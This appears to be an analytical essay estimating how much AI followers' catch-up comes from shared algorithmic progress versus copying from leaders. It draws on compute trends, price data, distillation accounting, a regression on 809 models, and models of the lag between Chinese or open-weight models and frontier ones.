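All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training small Transformers and small LSTMs, an older kind of network. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

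A gap like this can grow without limit as training compute increases. Suppose the part of a model's error that training can remove is proportional to C^−α with the old method and C^−β with the new one, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. If the old method needs C to reach some level, the new one needs less by a factor proportional to C^(1 − α/β), which grows with C. The new method may therefore save little compute in a small experiment but a great deal in a large one.

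The researchers extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. At that size, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data cuts it by another 3.7, and everything else they counted by 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, it may be only about 20×, or 1.3× a year, which is slower than the improvement in hardware.

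We should treat the larger numbers with caution. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers extrapolated the trend over about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in either exponent would change the answer a lot. They also left out reasoning models and ran no experiments on better data. Their small-scale results are more reliable. Multiplying the gains from individual changes implied a saving of 21.7×, but making all the changes at once saved only 7.9×, which matters for anyone who estimates a by adding up known improvements.

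Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that efficiency doubled about every seven months (3.3× a year) as training runs grew, but about every 13 months (1.9× a year) for someone who always trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the slower gain came from one change, the switch to Transformers. These figures differ somewhat from those in the revised paper.

A university group with a small budget therefore shouldn't expect to match the average trend. It may also miss the gains from reasoning training, because a model learns from this training only if it already solves some of the problems, and small models often don't. Forethought thinks these gains probably depend on scale but calls the evidence inconclusive. Filtering out poor training data, by contrast, seems to help small models, but one study found that it can hurt very large ones.

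For a company that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that used 10²⁶, scale is less of a problem, since both training runs are far beyond the point where Transformers pull ahead of LSTMs. The bigger problem is that a historical average may not apply to these two companies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2×. If the leader and the follower both use mixture-of-experts Transformers, neither gains an advantage over the other from the switch away from LSTMs, even though that switch accounts for most of the average since 2012.

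Data from 2023 onward are therefore a better guide to recent followers, despite being noisier. They point to fast progress from sources other than network design. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that, apart from the Transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency perhaps 10× since 2018, or less than 1.5× a year. An Epoch AI essay makes a similar point by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two networks don't look that different. The essay attributes most of the gain to better training data.

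If that's right, cost falls by less than training compute does, because good data is expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice tasks for their models, and Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. A follower that needs a tenth of the compute because it has better data still has to pay for that data or get it from someone else. The factor a should therefore apply only to the compute bill, with data counted separately.

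### What the price of using models adds

Prices offer a check that doesn't require anyone to guess training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices that companies charged for using language models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each price by the amount of text a model read and wrote while taking a test, which gives the cost of running the whole test. This matters because reasoning models can be cheap per word but use a great many words. They then fitted

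log(price) = constant + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

where performance is the test score on a scale that stretches out the differences near 0 and 100%. β₂ shows how fast the price falls for a given score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On a set of competition math problems it fell 11.7-fold a year, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. For software engineering the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but there were so few models that the data were also consistent with no fall at all.

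Companies might cut prices because their costs have fallen or because competitors force them to accept lower profits. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can serve, so competition should already keep their prices close to cost. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the math problems. The researchers attributed the faster fall among other models to competition. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year (a factor of 1.43).

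| Yearly factor | Science questions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Competition (all models compared with open ones) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| What remains | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The remaining decline is about 3× a year, which they interpret as software progress. Using the newer hardware factor of 1.49 would lower the unrounded figure only slightly, to about 3.1×. The estimated effect of competition is much less certain. It's negligible on one test and larger than the hardware effect on the other, and the intervals for open and closed models overlap.

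The 3× figure also describes the best offers on the market. Among all open-weight models, including those that cost more than an equally good rival, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone would produce. The researchers think this is partly because developers optimize for other things, such as speed. A typical follower may therefore not keep up with the 3× trend.

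Prices fell faster for more capable models. They fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. A follower that matches a recent frontier model may therefore see prices fall faster than one that matches an older, weaker model.

These figures measure the cost of running models, so they can't replace estimates of training costs. A developer can lower running costs by training a smaller model for longer, which raises the cost of training. Still, the 3× figure comes from different data and agrees with the lower training estimates, which is some reason to keep those estimates in the range.

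### Which cost trend to use

For a company matching a frontier developer's model, an h of 1.5 and an a between 3 and 10 seem reasonable, with 6 as a middle value. The low end fits the long historical average, the task-length estimate and the price data. The high end fits the median result for fixed capability and Ho's judgment about all training. Progress may also have sped up since the older estimates. Epoch AI finds that the best models' scores on its capability index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

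Estimates of a above 10 rely more heavily on short trend lines with few models, and on scores that reasoning models achieve partly through extra computing during use. Such values are still possible, as is a value of 2, so a claim about copying is much stronger if it holds for every a from 2 to 20.

The table applies these values to the $100 million leader and the $10 million follower.

| a | Cost trend (h × a) | Trend price after six months | λ after six months | Trend price after one year | λ after one year |
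|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | $58 million | 83% | $33 million | 70% |
| 3 | 4.5 | $47 million | 79% | $22 million | 55% |
| 6 | 9 | $33 million | 70% | $11 million | 10% |
| 10 | 15 | $26 million | 61% | $6.7 million | below zero |
| 20 | 30 | $18 million | 45% | $3.3 million | below zero |

After a year, λ again depends almost entirely on a, but after six months λ is at least 45% even at the fastest rate in the table. A large saving soon after the leader's model is therefore much harder to explain by falling costs, if the dates are right and the leader's own training run wasn't wasteful.

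## Can the data separate shared progress from copied know-how?

Researchers estimate the cost trend from models that companies have built, and many of those companies read the leaders' papers, hired their staff or trained on their models' outputs. The trend therefore already includes some savings from leakage, so it understates what a follower would have paid without any. When we subtract the trend from a follower's saving, we also subtract part of the saving that came from leakage.

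Published methods are fairly easy to handle because we already chose to count them as part of the trend. Channels that reach only some developers are harder. Among these, we can trace the error step by step only for distillation.

### How copying shows up as software progress

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model's answers, or from its probabilities for each next word. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, split the computation behind a student into three parts:

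total compute = student's training + teacher's work for the student + teacher's own training

Their equation can include or leave out each of the two teacher terms, depending on the situation. For example, a company includes the term for training the teacher only if it doesn't already own a suitable one.

Estimates of a model's training compute usually leave out both the compute used to generate its synthetic data, which is text written by another model (the teacher), and the compute used to train that teacher. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that Epoch's own figures count pre-training and post-training but exclude synthetic data generation. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Training the teacher usually takes much more compute than generating the data.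 If a student model matches an older model with a tenth of the counted compute, the trend in training compute will show a tenfold gain in software, even if the whole gain came from the teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues tested what happens when the teacher's training goes back into the total, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distilling a single student then always gave a worse model than spending the same total on training the student directly. If a teacher already existed, distillation was cheaper up to a certain budget, and beyond that ordinary training caught up. So for a single student, distillation doesn't reduce the computation needed. It relies on computation that somebody has already paid for. (A teacher with many students can still save compute overall, because they share its cost.)

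The classic example is DistilBERT, which Hugging Face made from Google's language model BERT in 2019. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, kept every second layer of BERT, with its trained weights, and then trained the smaller network to reproduce BERT's predictions. DistilBERT had 40% fewer parameters but kept 97% of BERT's performance, scoring 77.0 on a standard set of language tests compared with BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3% as much compute as BERT's. On a graph of compute against release date, that would look like a 33-fold improvement in about a year, but DistilBERT was possible only because Google had already trained BERT and released the weights.

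Starting from BERT's weights helped the student model at least as much as training it to match BERT's predictions. The score fell by 3.7 points when Sanh and colleagues started from random weights instead, and by 3.0 when they stopped training the student to match BERT's predictions. A follower that can only buy answers from a closed model can't copy its weights, so it gets less help than Hugging Face did.

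I'd be wary of the 3% figure, which doesn't appear in the DistilBERT paper.

Sanh and colleagues report that training took eight graphics chips about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They compare this with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT that took more computing to train, using 1,024 chips for a day. The 720 chip-hours are 2.9% of RoBERTa's total, so the 3% figure may describe the saving relative to RoBERTa, and the saving relative to BERT could be much smaller. The accounting error works the same way whatever the size of the saving.

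### Subtracting too much or too little

Suppose *a* is the yearly software factor that researchers measure, and a₀ is what it would have been without the leakage we're interested in. We want to subtract a₀ but we only have *a*. If we subtract the whole measured trend, we understate λ, the imitation advantage. If we subtract nothing, we overstate it. The true value lies between the two results only under these assumptions:

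- Leakage made the measured trend faster. This could be false if developers that can copy do less research of their own, so that fewer new methods appear.
- Costs would not have risen without leakage. This is the safest of the assumptions, since chips were getting cheaper anyway.
- The measured trend has no other large errors. If it misses half of the real progress in post-training, for example, *a* could be below a₀ even though it includes some copying.
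- The follower was otherwise an average developer paying ordinary prices, the leader didn't waste compute, and the two models are equally capable.

We can tighten the upper limit by subtracting only the hardware trend, a reasonable adjustment in every counterfactual except the one with no leader. For the $10 million follower a year behind a $100 million leader, with h at 1.5, this lowers the upper limit from 90% to 85%. The lower limit is 10% if *a* is 6. The table shows how λ changes between these limits as more of the measured software progress depends on leakage.

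| Share of measured progress that depends on leakage (log scale) | Software factor without leakage, a₀ | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10% |
| 25% | 3.8 | 42% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 63% |
| 75% | 1.6 | 77% |
| All | 1 | 85% |

Nobody has measured the share in the first column. Even a modest share matters, because increasing it from zero to a quarter raises λ from 10% to 42%.

How much copying contaminates the trend also depends on how researchers estimated it. In the fixed-capability method, the developer of the first model on each line had no equally good outside model to learn from, but every later developer did. The slope therefore includes whatever the later developers saved by copying.

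Copying biases methods that fit all models at once only if it becomes more common or more useful over time. If every model in every year gets a threefold saving from a teacher, the saving cancels out of the trend. If no model has a teacher in the first year and half get that saving in the second, the average saving in the second year is a factor of 1.7 (the square root of 3), and the measured trend is too fast by that factor.

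The older estimate of about 3× a year is probably the better baseline for judging how much followers gain from training on stronger models' outputs, because most of the models behind it were built before that practice became widespread. The estimate still includes know-how that spread through papers and hiring.

### Should researchers leave out distilled models?

An obvious remedy is to remove distilled models before estimating the trend. Ho and colleagues did this in their main analysis because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute in a model's final training run, and a teacher model's contribution would obscure that relationship.

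Aaron Scher, who estimated a faster trend with the fixed-capability method, considers the exclusion unprincipled. Scher argues that developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones, so anyone who wants to know how quickly others will catch up should include that help. Ho and colleagues accept that the exclusion is also hard to apply in practice, because developers often don't disclose whether they used a teacher model. OpenAI's o3, for instance, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

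Whether to include distilled models depends on the question. Someone forecasting when a dangerous capability will become cheap should include them, because the people who obtain the capability won't care where the saving came from. Someone studying what compute and methods can achieve at the frontier has good reason to exclude them. Epoch AI points out that distillation lets a company that has trained models only up to 10²⁵ FLOP reproduce those models' abilities more cheaply, but doesn't give it the abilities of a model trained with more compute.

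To estimate leakage, we would want a third sample that excludes models that learned from another company's model but keeps those that learned from a model by the same developer. A company that distills its own large model into a small one hasn't received anything from a rival.

Including distilled models made little difference to Ho and colleagues' result. Their estimate was about 6× a year without distilled models and about 5× with them, and the ranges overlap heavily. Part of the difference comes from adding a fourth model family, Qwen 2.5, to the calculation of how capability rises with compute. When they used only one family at a time, the estimate was 5× with or without distilled models for the first Llama generation, 3× with them and 4× without for Llama 2, and 20× in both cases for Llama 3.1.

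This is some evidence that the labeled distilled models don't determine the main estimate, but only weak evidence that copying saves little. The estimate follows the most capable models of each period, and distilled models are often smaller, weaker versions of them, so adding them should hardly change it. And if the sample meant to exclude distilled models also contains some with undisclosed teachers, the comparison is between two samples that both include distilled models.

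### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues took a different approach, separating progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies, which they call "secret sauce". They collected release dates, estimated training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models because they couldn't count the computation those models use while answering. They then fitted

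ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Release dates are divided into three periods, each lasting nine months to a year, and all models released in the same period have the same period effect. All models from the same company have the same developer effect, and the model effect is whatever remains.

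They estimate β at 0.789, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.789. This lets us express any other effect as an equivalent increase in compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

The effect for the last period is 0.692 relative to the first, which means a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. Spread evenly over that time, this is roughly 3.5× a year, near the low end of the range we used for the trend.

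The effect for the middle period is 0.702, so all of the measured improvement had happened by then. Converting the coefficients for smaller groups in the same way shows that the size of the gain also depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

| Models included | Number of models | Implied shared progress over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 7.5× |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 2.2× |
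| Major developers, models with less compute | 61 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, models with more compute | 61 | 51× |

The 2.2× and 1.7× are statistically indistinguishable from no progress at all. We shouldn't treat 7.5× as a rate that applies to every follower.

Mertens and colleagues measured developer effects relative to a group of small developers. DeepSeek's effect is equivalent to 2.3 times as much compute, Microsoft's to 60.5 times and Nvidia's to about 61 times. The top two companies have both used larger models to help make small ones. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft's earlier Phi models largely distilled OpenAI's GPT-4's abilities. Phi-4 itself beat GPT-4 on science and math questions, so Microsoft's own methods clearly contributed too. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models, better data and engineering as possible ingredients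 of a company's secret sauce.

#### The missing parent model

Nvidia's Minitron 4B shows how much the omitted compute can matter. Mertens and colleagues use it to illustrate how much less compute a fixed level of performance now takes. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6% after about 10²³·¹ FLOP of training, while Minitron 4B scored 18.0% after 10²¹·⁴. They attribute this 50-fold reduction in roughly equal parts to shared progress and to company secret sauce.

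*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia built the Minitron models. Nvidia started with a 15.6-billion-parameter model that it had already trained on 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It removed the parts that contributed least, then retrained the rest on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original.

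A standard approximation puts training compute at 6 × parameters × tokens. For Minitron 4B's retraining, this gives 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which matches the 10²¹·⁴ in the comparison. The comparison omits the parent model's training, which took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, over 300 times as much. Including it turns the 50-fold reduction into a sixfold increase over Flan UL2.

Counting all of the parent model's training compute toward one small model is also unfair, since Nvidia could use the parent for other things. Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that producing a family of three models this way took 1.8 times less compute than training each one from scratch. That saving is real but far smaller than 50-fold. A follower without its own large model can get the bigger saving only by using someone else's.

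Nvidia distilled its own model in this example, so no leakage took place. A large developer effect can therefore include a lot of distillation without any copying from a rival.

When a developer fine-tunes another company's open model, Mertens and colleagues assign the new model the number of tokens used to train the original. The dataset therefore counts a leader's training run when a follower builds on the leader's weights, but not when it trains on the leader's outputs. This affects much of the sample, since 770 of the models on their main source, a public leaderboard, derive from 211 base models.

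#### Compute at the frontier

The finding that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from splitting the best models' scores into the terms of the regression. Compute accounts for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The calculation puts GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on an outsider's estimate. That is probably too high, because it is eight times the compute of Grok 4's later run. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute still contributed most to the improvement at the frontier.

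The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, which replaced GPT-4.5 in that check, also looks too high. The dataset lists about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates only 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The likely explanation is that the formula counts all of V3's parameters, not just the fraction that its mixture-of-experts design uses for each token. Overstating compute makes a developer look less efficient, so DeepSeek's 2.3× is probably an underestimate.

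We can infer little about followers from the frontier result. A leader has no stronger outside model to learn from, so we would expect compute and its own research to explain most of its performance. A follower can reach the same score partly by learning from a stronger model.

### Why neither effect measures leakage

Leakage can end up in any of the three unexplained terms, depending on how many developers it reached and for how long. We therefore can't isolate it by treating the period effect as general progress and the developer effect as private knowledge.

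| Term in the regression | Leakage it can contain | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Period effect | Methods, outputs or know-how that reached most developers at about the same time | Independent discoveries that spread through the field |
| Developer effect | A company's lasting access to a teacher or to a leader's former staff | Its own methods, data and engineering |
| Model effect | Help from a teacher with one particular model | Specialization, luck and errors in the compute estimate |

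If OpenAI publishes a method and everyone adopts it, the period effect rises. If one company obtains the same method by hiring an OpenAI researcher and uses it in all its models, that company's developer effect rises instead, just as it would if the company had invented the method. OpenAI's developer effect is equivalent to using about 10 times as much compute (with a very wide margin of error), and the effect for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, is equivalent to using about 7 times as much. The regression cannot show how much of either effect came from invention and how much from imitation.

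The comparison group is small developers, who often build on open models from larger companies. A developer effect of zero means only that a company did about as well with its compute as these small developers did, so the company may still have learned from the leaders.

The model effects include a 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same company, which is also hard to interpret. If a company trains one large model and distills it into several small ones, the teacher will look inefficient and the students very efficient, even though the same people built them all. On a separate math test the spread is 186-fold, perhaps because some developers trained particular models heavily for math, but training on a rival's answers to math problems could produce the same pattern.

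### The variable that is missing

To estimate leakage, researchers would need to add a measure of each model's exposure to the leader:

log-odds of the score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + γ × exposure + model effect

Here γ (gamma) is how much the score improves with each unit of exposure when compute, period and developer stay the same. The formula for converting effects into compute then gives the imitation advantage for training compute:

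λ = 1 − 10^(−γ × exposure ÷ β)

For example, if exposure raised a model's log-odds by 0.4 and β were 0.789, the follower would have needed 3.2 times as much compute without the leader's help, and λ would be 69%.

Analysts should measure exposure to each channel separately. Epoch AI distinguishes between inventing new methods, replicating a leader's methods and training on a leader's outputs, and only the last two count as leakage. For outputs, analysts could record how many tokens a developer collected and which model generated them. For know-how, they could record how many researchers the developer hired from the leader and how long ago those researchers left. Analysts would need the same records for leaders, since leaders also gain know-how from followers.

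Researchers also need records in which companies' exposure to a leader's model changes at different times, such as when one company starts using it as a teacher and a similar company doesn't. If every developer gains access in the same month, the period effect absorbs the benefit, and if one company has access throughout while another never does, the developer effects absorb it.

A regression that gives every token the same value could still get γ wrong, because a token's value depends on both the teacher and the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that a better teacher helps a student only up to a point, after which the student gets worse because it can't imitate the teacher well enough.

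Hidden copying would usually make γ too small. Suppose half of all models used a leader's outputs, and that this cut the compute they needed threefold. If researchers misclassified a fifth of the copying models as clean and a fifth of the clean models as copying, the measured saving would be about 1.9-fold. Developers have reason not to disclose unauthorized copying, so errors of this size are quite possible.

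Even perfect records wouldn't be enough to separate copied know-how from shared progress, because companies choose how much to copy. Copying might look less useful than it is if struggling companies rely on it heavily, or more useful if very capable companies are better at collecting and using a leader's outputs. Developers in the same market also tend to improve together for reasons unrelated to each other's work, which makes the effect of copying hard to isolate. Economists call this difficulty the reflection problem. The most informative changes in followers' exposure to a leader's model would therefore be ones they didn't choose, such as the leader suddenly withdrawing the model from one country while leaving it available in another.

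## Does a short, steady lag show that the follower is copying?

Outsiders rarely know what a model cost, but they can see when it came out and how well it scores. Arguments about copying therefore often start from the lag, which is the time since the leader first had the follower's current capability. A follower could stay a few months behind without learning from the leader's models, though it's natural to suspect such learning if Chinese developers keep that close to American ones year after year with far fewer chips.

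### How far behind followers are

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and measured how long it had been since the best American score was at or below that level. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

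Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so comparisons of open and closed models measure much the same gap. Using the same index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind on average in the first five months of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

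The best open-weight model in cybersecurity in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Other evaluators don't find followers especially weak in cybersecurity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was about six months behind overall but only four months behind in cybersecurity.

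These lags are short, but they aren't very steady. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for recent models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports lags on the Artificial Analysis index ranging from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

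### Looking backward and looking forward

All of these are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A forward-looking lag measures how long the follower will take to get to where the leader is now. If the gap is D points, the leader gains s points a year and the follower gains f points a year, then

backward lag = D ÷ s

forward lag = D ÷ f

A follower's lag equals the time it needs to reach the leader's current level only if both improve at the same rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and finds that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. The gap is therefore 0.8 of a doubling, which took closed models 4.4 months but should take open models only 3.1. Closed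 models would keep improving in the meantime, so if both rates lasted, open models would draw level with them in about 11 months.

Epoch's index gives a very different forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, July 2026) estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. But the Chinese trend would not reach Claude Mythos Preview's estimated score until March 2027, a forward-looking lag of 11 months from Anthropic's announcement of the model in April 2026.

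That forecast may have been too pessimistic about Chinese developers. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 in early November, and Fable 5.1 scores higher on Epoch's index than Mythos Preview is estimated to. If the match also holds on Epoch's index, the wait was about seven months. It may not, because Kimi K3 looked more than three months closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index than on Epoch's.

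In cybersecurity, a follower can acquire a dangerous ability before it matches the leader's score. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete attacks on software by itself, about five months after Mythos Preview became the first model that could. Yet in October GLM-5.3 still scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview.

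### What distorts the measurements

The lag grows each day that passes without a new release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the other 29 days accumulated while no open-weight developer released anything better. A lag averaged over every day will therefore be longer than one measured only on followers' release dates.

Jumps also explain why a gap in points doesn't convert neatly into months. When a leader releases a much better model, the gap in points widens immediately, but the lag in months grows only as time passes. Epoch found a four-month lag for open models, with an average gap of 8 ECI points. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

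A lag measured between public release dates leaves out the time that leaders spend with unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. The company announced the model in April for selected users only, and Claude Fable 5, which has about the same ECI score, came out in June. Raschka measures Ergo's 177-day lag from Fable 5's release. If the February version was already as good, the lag from that date is 282 days. Followers have unreleased models too, so the measured lag is too short only if leaders hold theirs back for longer. Scaling01 thinks they do, partly because American developers test more thoroughly for safety.

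Training for popular benchmarks can also shorten the measured lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index, but on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, it scored below a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. A short lag is better evidence of copying if it also appears on tests that developers can't prepare for.

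### A lag without leakage

To see what lag we should expect without leakage, suppose that the leader and the follower have equally good software on any given date, because both use only shared progress. As before, shared progress includes everything the leader publishes. The follower has 1/R of the leader's training compute, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The follower's effective compute today is then the same as the leader's was at the time when the leader had R times less than it has now. That was

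lag = ln R ÷ ln g

years ago. The lag stays the same from year to year as long as R and g do.

The growth factor g is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly software factor, a. Epoch AI used to estimate that training compute grew 4–5× a year, and now estimates about 5×, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Spending data roughly agree. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute grows 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much computation every year, their compute grows by about 6× and 4.5×. The spending figures include the cost of serving customers, so this is only a rough check.

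The compute ratio R is less certain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7. Comparing individual models gives a wide range. Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 16 times its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking but about four times its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the overall disadvantage at 10 to 100 times, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

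The table shows the lag without leakage when training compute grows 5× a year.

| Leader's compute advantage, R | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 months | 3.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 7 | 8.6 months | 6.9 months | 6.0 months |
| 10 | 10.2 months | 8.1 months | 7.1 months |
| 30 | 15.1 months | 12.0 months | 10.4 months |
| 100 | 20.4 months | 16.2 months | 14.1 months |

With a tenfold compute gap, we should expect a lag of about 7 to 10 months, because at these growth rates the leader itself had only a tenth as much effective compute that long ago. (Using 4.5× for compute growth instead of 5× gives 7 to 11 months.) The seven-month average for Chinese models is at the low end of this range, so shared progress and less compute could explain it without any copying.

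The lags of three or four months are harder to explain. If a is 6, a follower four months behind has about a third of the leader's effective compute. If it has only a tenth of the leader's training compute, it must get 3.2 times as much out of each operation. This factor is again a residual, so it needn't come from copying, and it could disappear once we correct the lag for release delays. If leaders wait three or four months longer than followers to release their models, the true lag is seven or eight months, which is again about what we'd expect without leakage.

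The weakest assumption is that the follower's software is as good as the leader's. A developer with less compute can run fewer experiments, and Epoch AI argues that compute-rich companies are, if anything, more likely to find new methods. If the follower's methods were only half as efficient as the leader's, the expected lag at a = 6 and R = 10 would rise from 8.1 to 10.6 months, and a seven-month lag would be short enough to need another explanation. If the follower's methods are as good only because it hires the leader's staff or trains on the leader's outputs, the calculation already includes leakage.

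### A lag with nothing but leakage

Now suppose instead that the follower does no research, has all the compute it needs and improves only by absorbing what the leader knows. The more there is to learn, the faster it improves. If the leader gains s points a year and the follower closes the gap D at a rate φ (phi), the gap changes each year by

s − φD

The gap stops changing when D equals s ÷ φ. The leader takes D ÷ s years to gain D points, so the lag is 1 ÷ φ years. If φ is 1.7 a year, the lag settles at about seven months. If something pushes the follower further behind, half of the extra gap disappears within five months.

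A follower that learns everything from the leader can have the same steady seven-month lag as one that learns nothing privately from it. Measuring the lag more precisely wouldn't help us tell them apart, because the model of each follower has a number we can adjust to match any lag we observe.

### What would tell the two apart

Doubling the leader's compute advantage adds ln 2 ÷ ln g to the lag in the first model, or 2.4 months if a is 6, and adds nothing in the second. Indexes disagree by more than 2.4 months, so the test needs a larger change in the compute ratio, such as a tenfold increase, which would add about eight months in the first model.

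Even then, we would learn more about compute than about leakage. Real followers probably do some research and some copying. If leakage cuts the compute they need by a constant factor k, the lag is ln(R ÷ k) ÷ ln g, and doubling R still adds 2.4 months. So a lag that grows with R would rule out the leakage-only model, but it wouldn't show that leakage is zero.

We would learn more if the leader stopped improving. Suppose it stops when the follower is seven months behind, while shared progress continues at the same rate.

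| Time since the leader stopped | No leakage | Nothing but leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 50% of the gap remains | 61% of the gap remains |
| 7 months | The follower has caught up | 37% remains |
| 14 months | The follower leads by as much as it once trailed | 14% remains |

If the leader paused, a follower with its own sources of progress would overtake it, but one that could only copy never would. The difference would be small in the first few months, so a brief pause would show little about which kind a follower is. Pausing only one company wouldn't be enough either, since followers could learn from the others.

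Faster progress throughout the field would be another way to test the two models. In the first, the lag in months shrinks when g rises, because the same compute gap equals fewer months of progress. In the second, the lag stays at 1 ÷ φ however fast the leader moves.

### Has the compute gap stayed the same?

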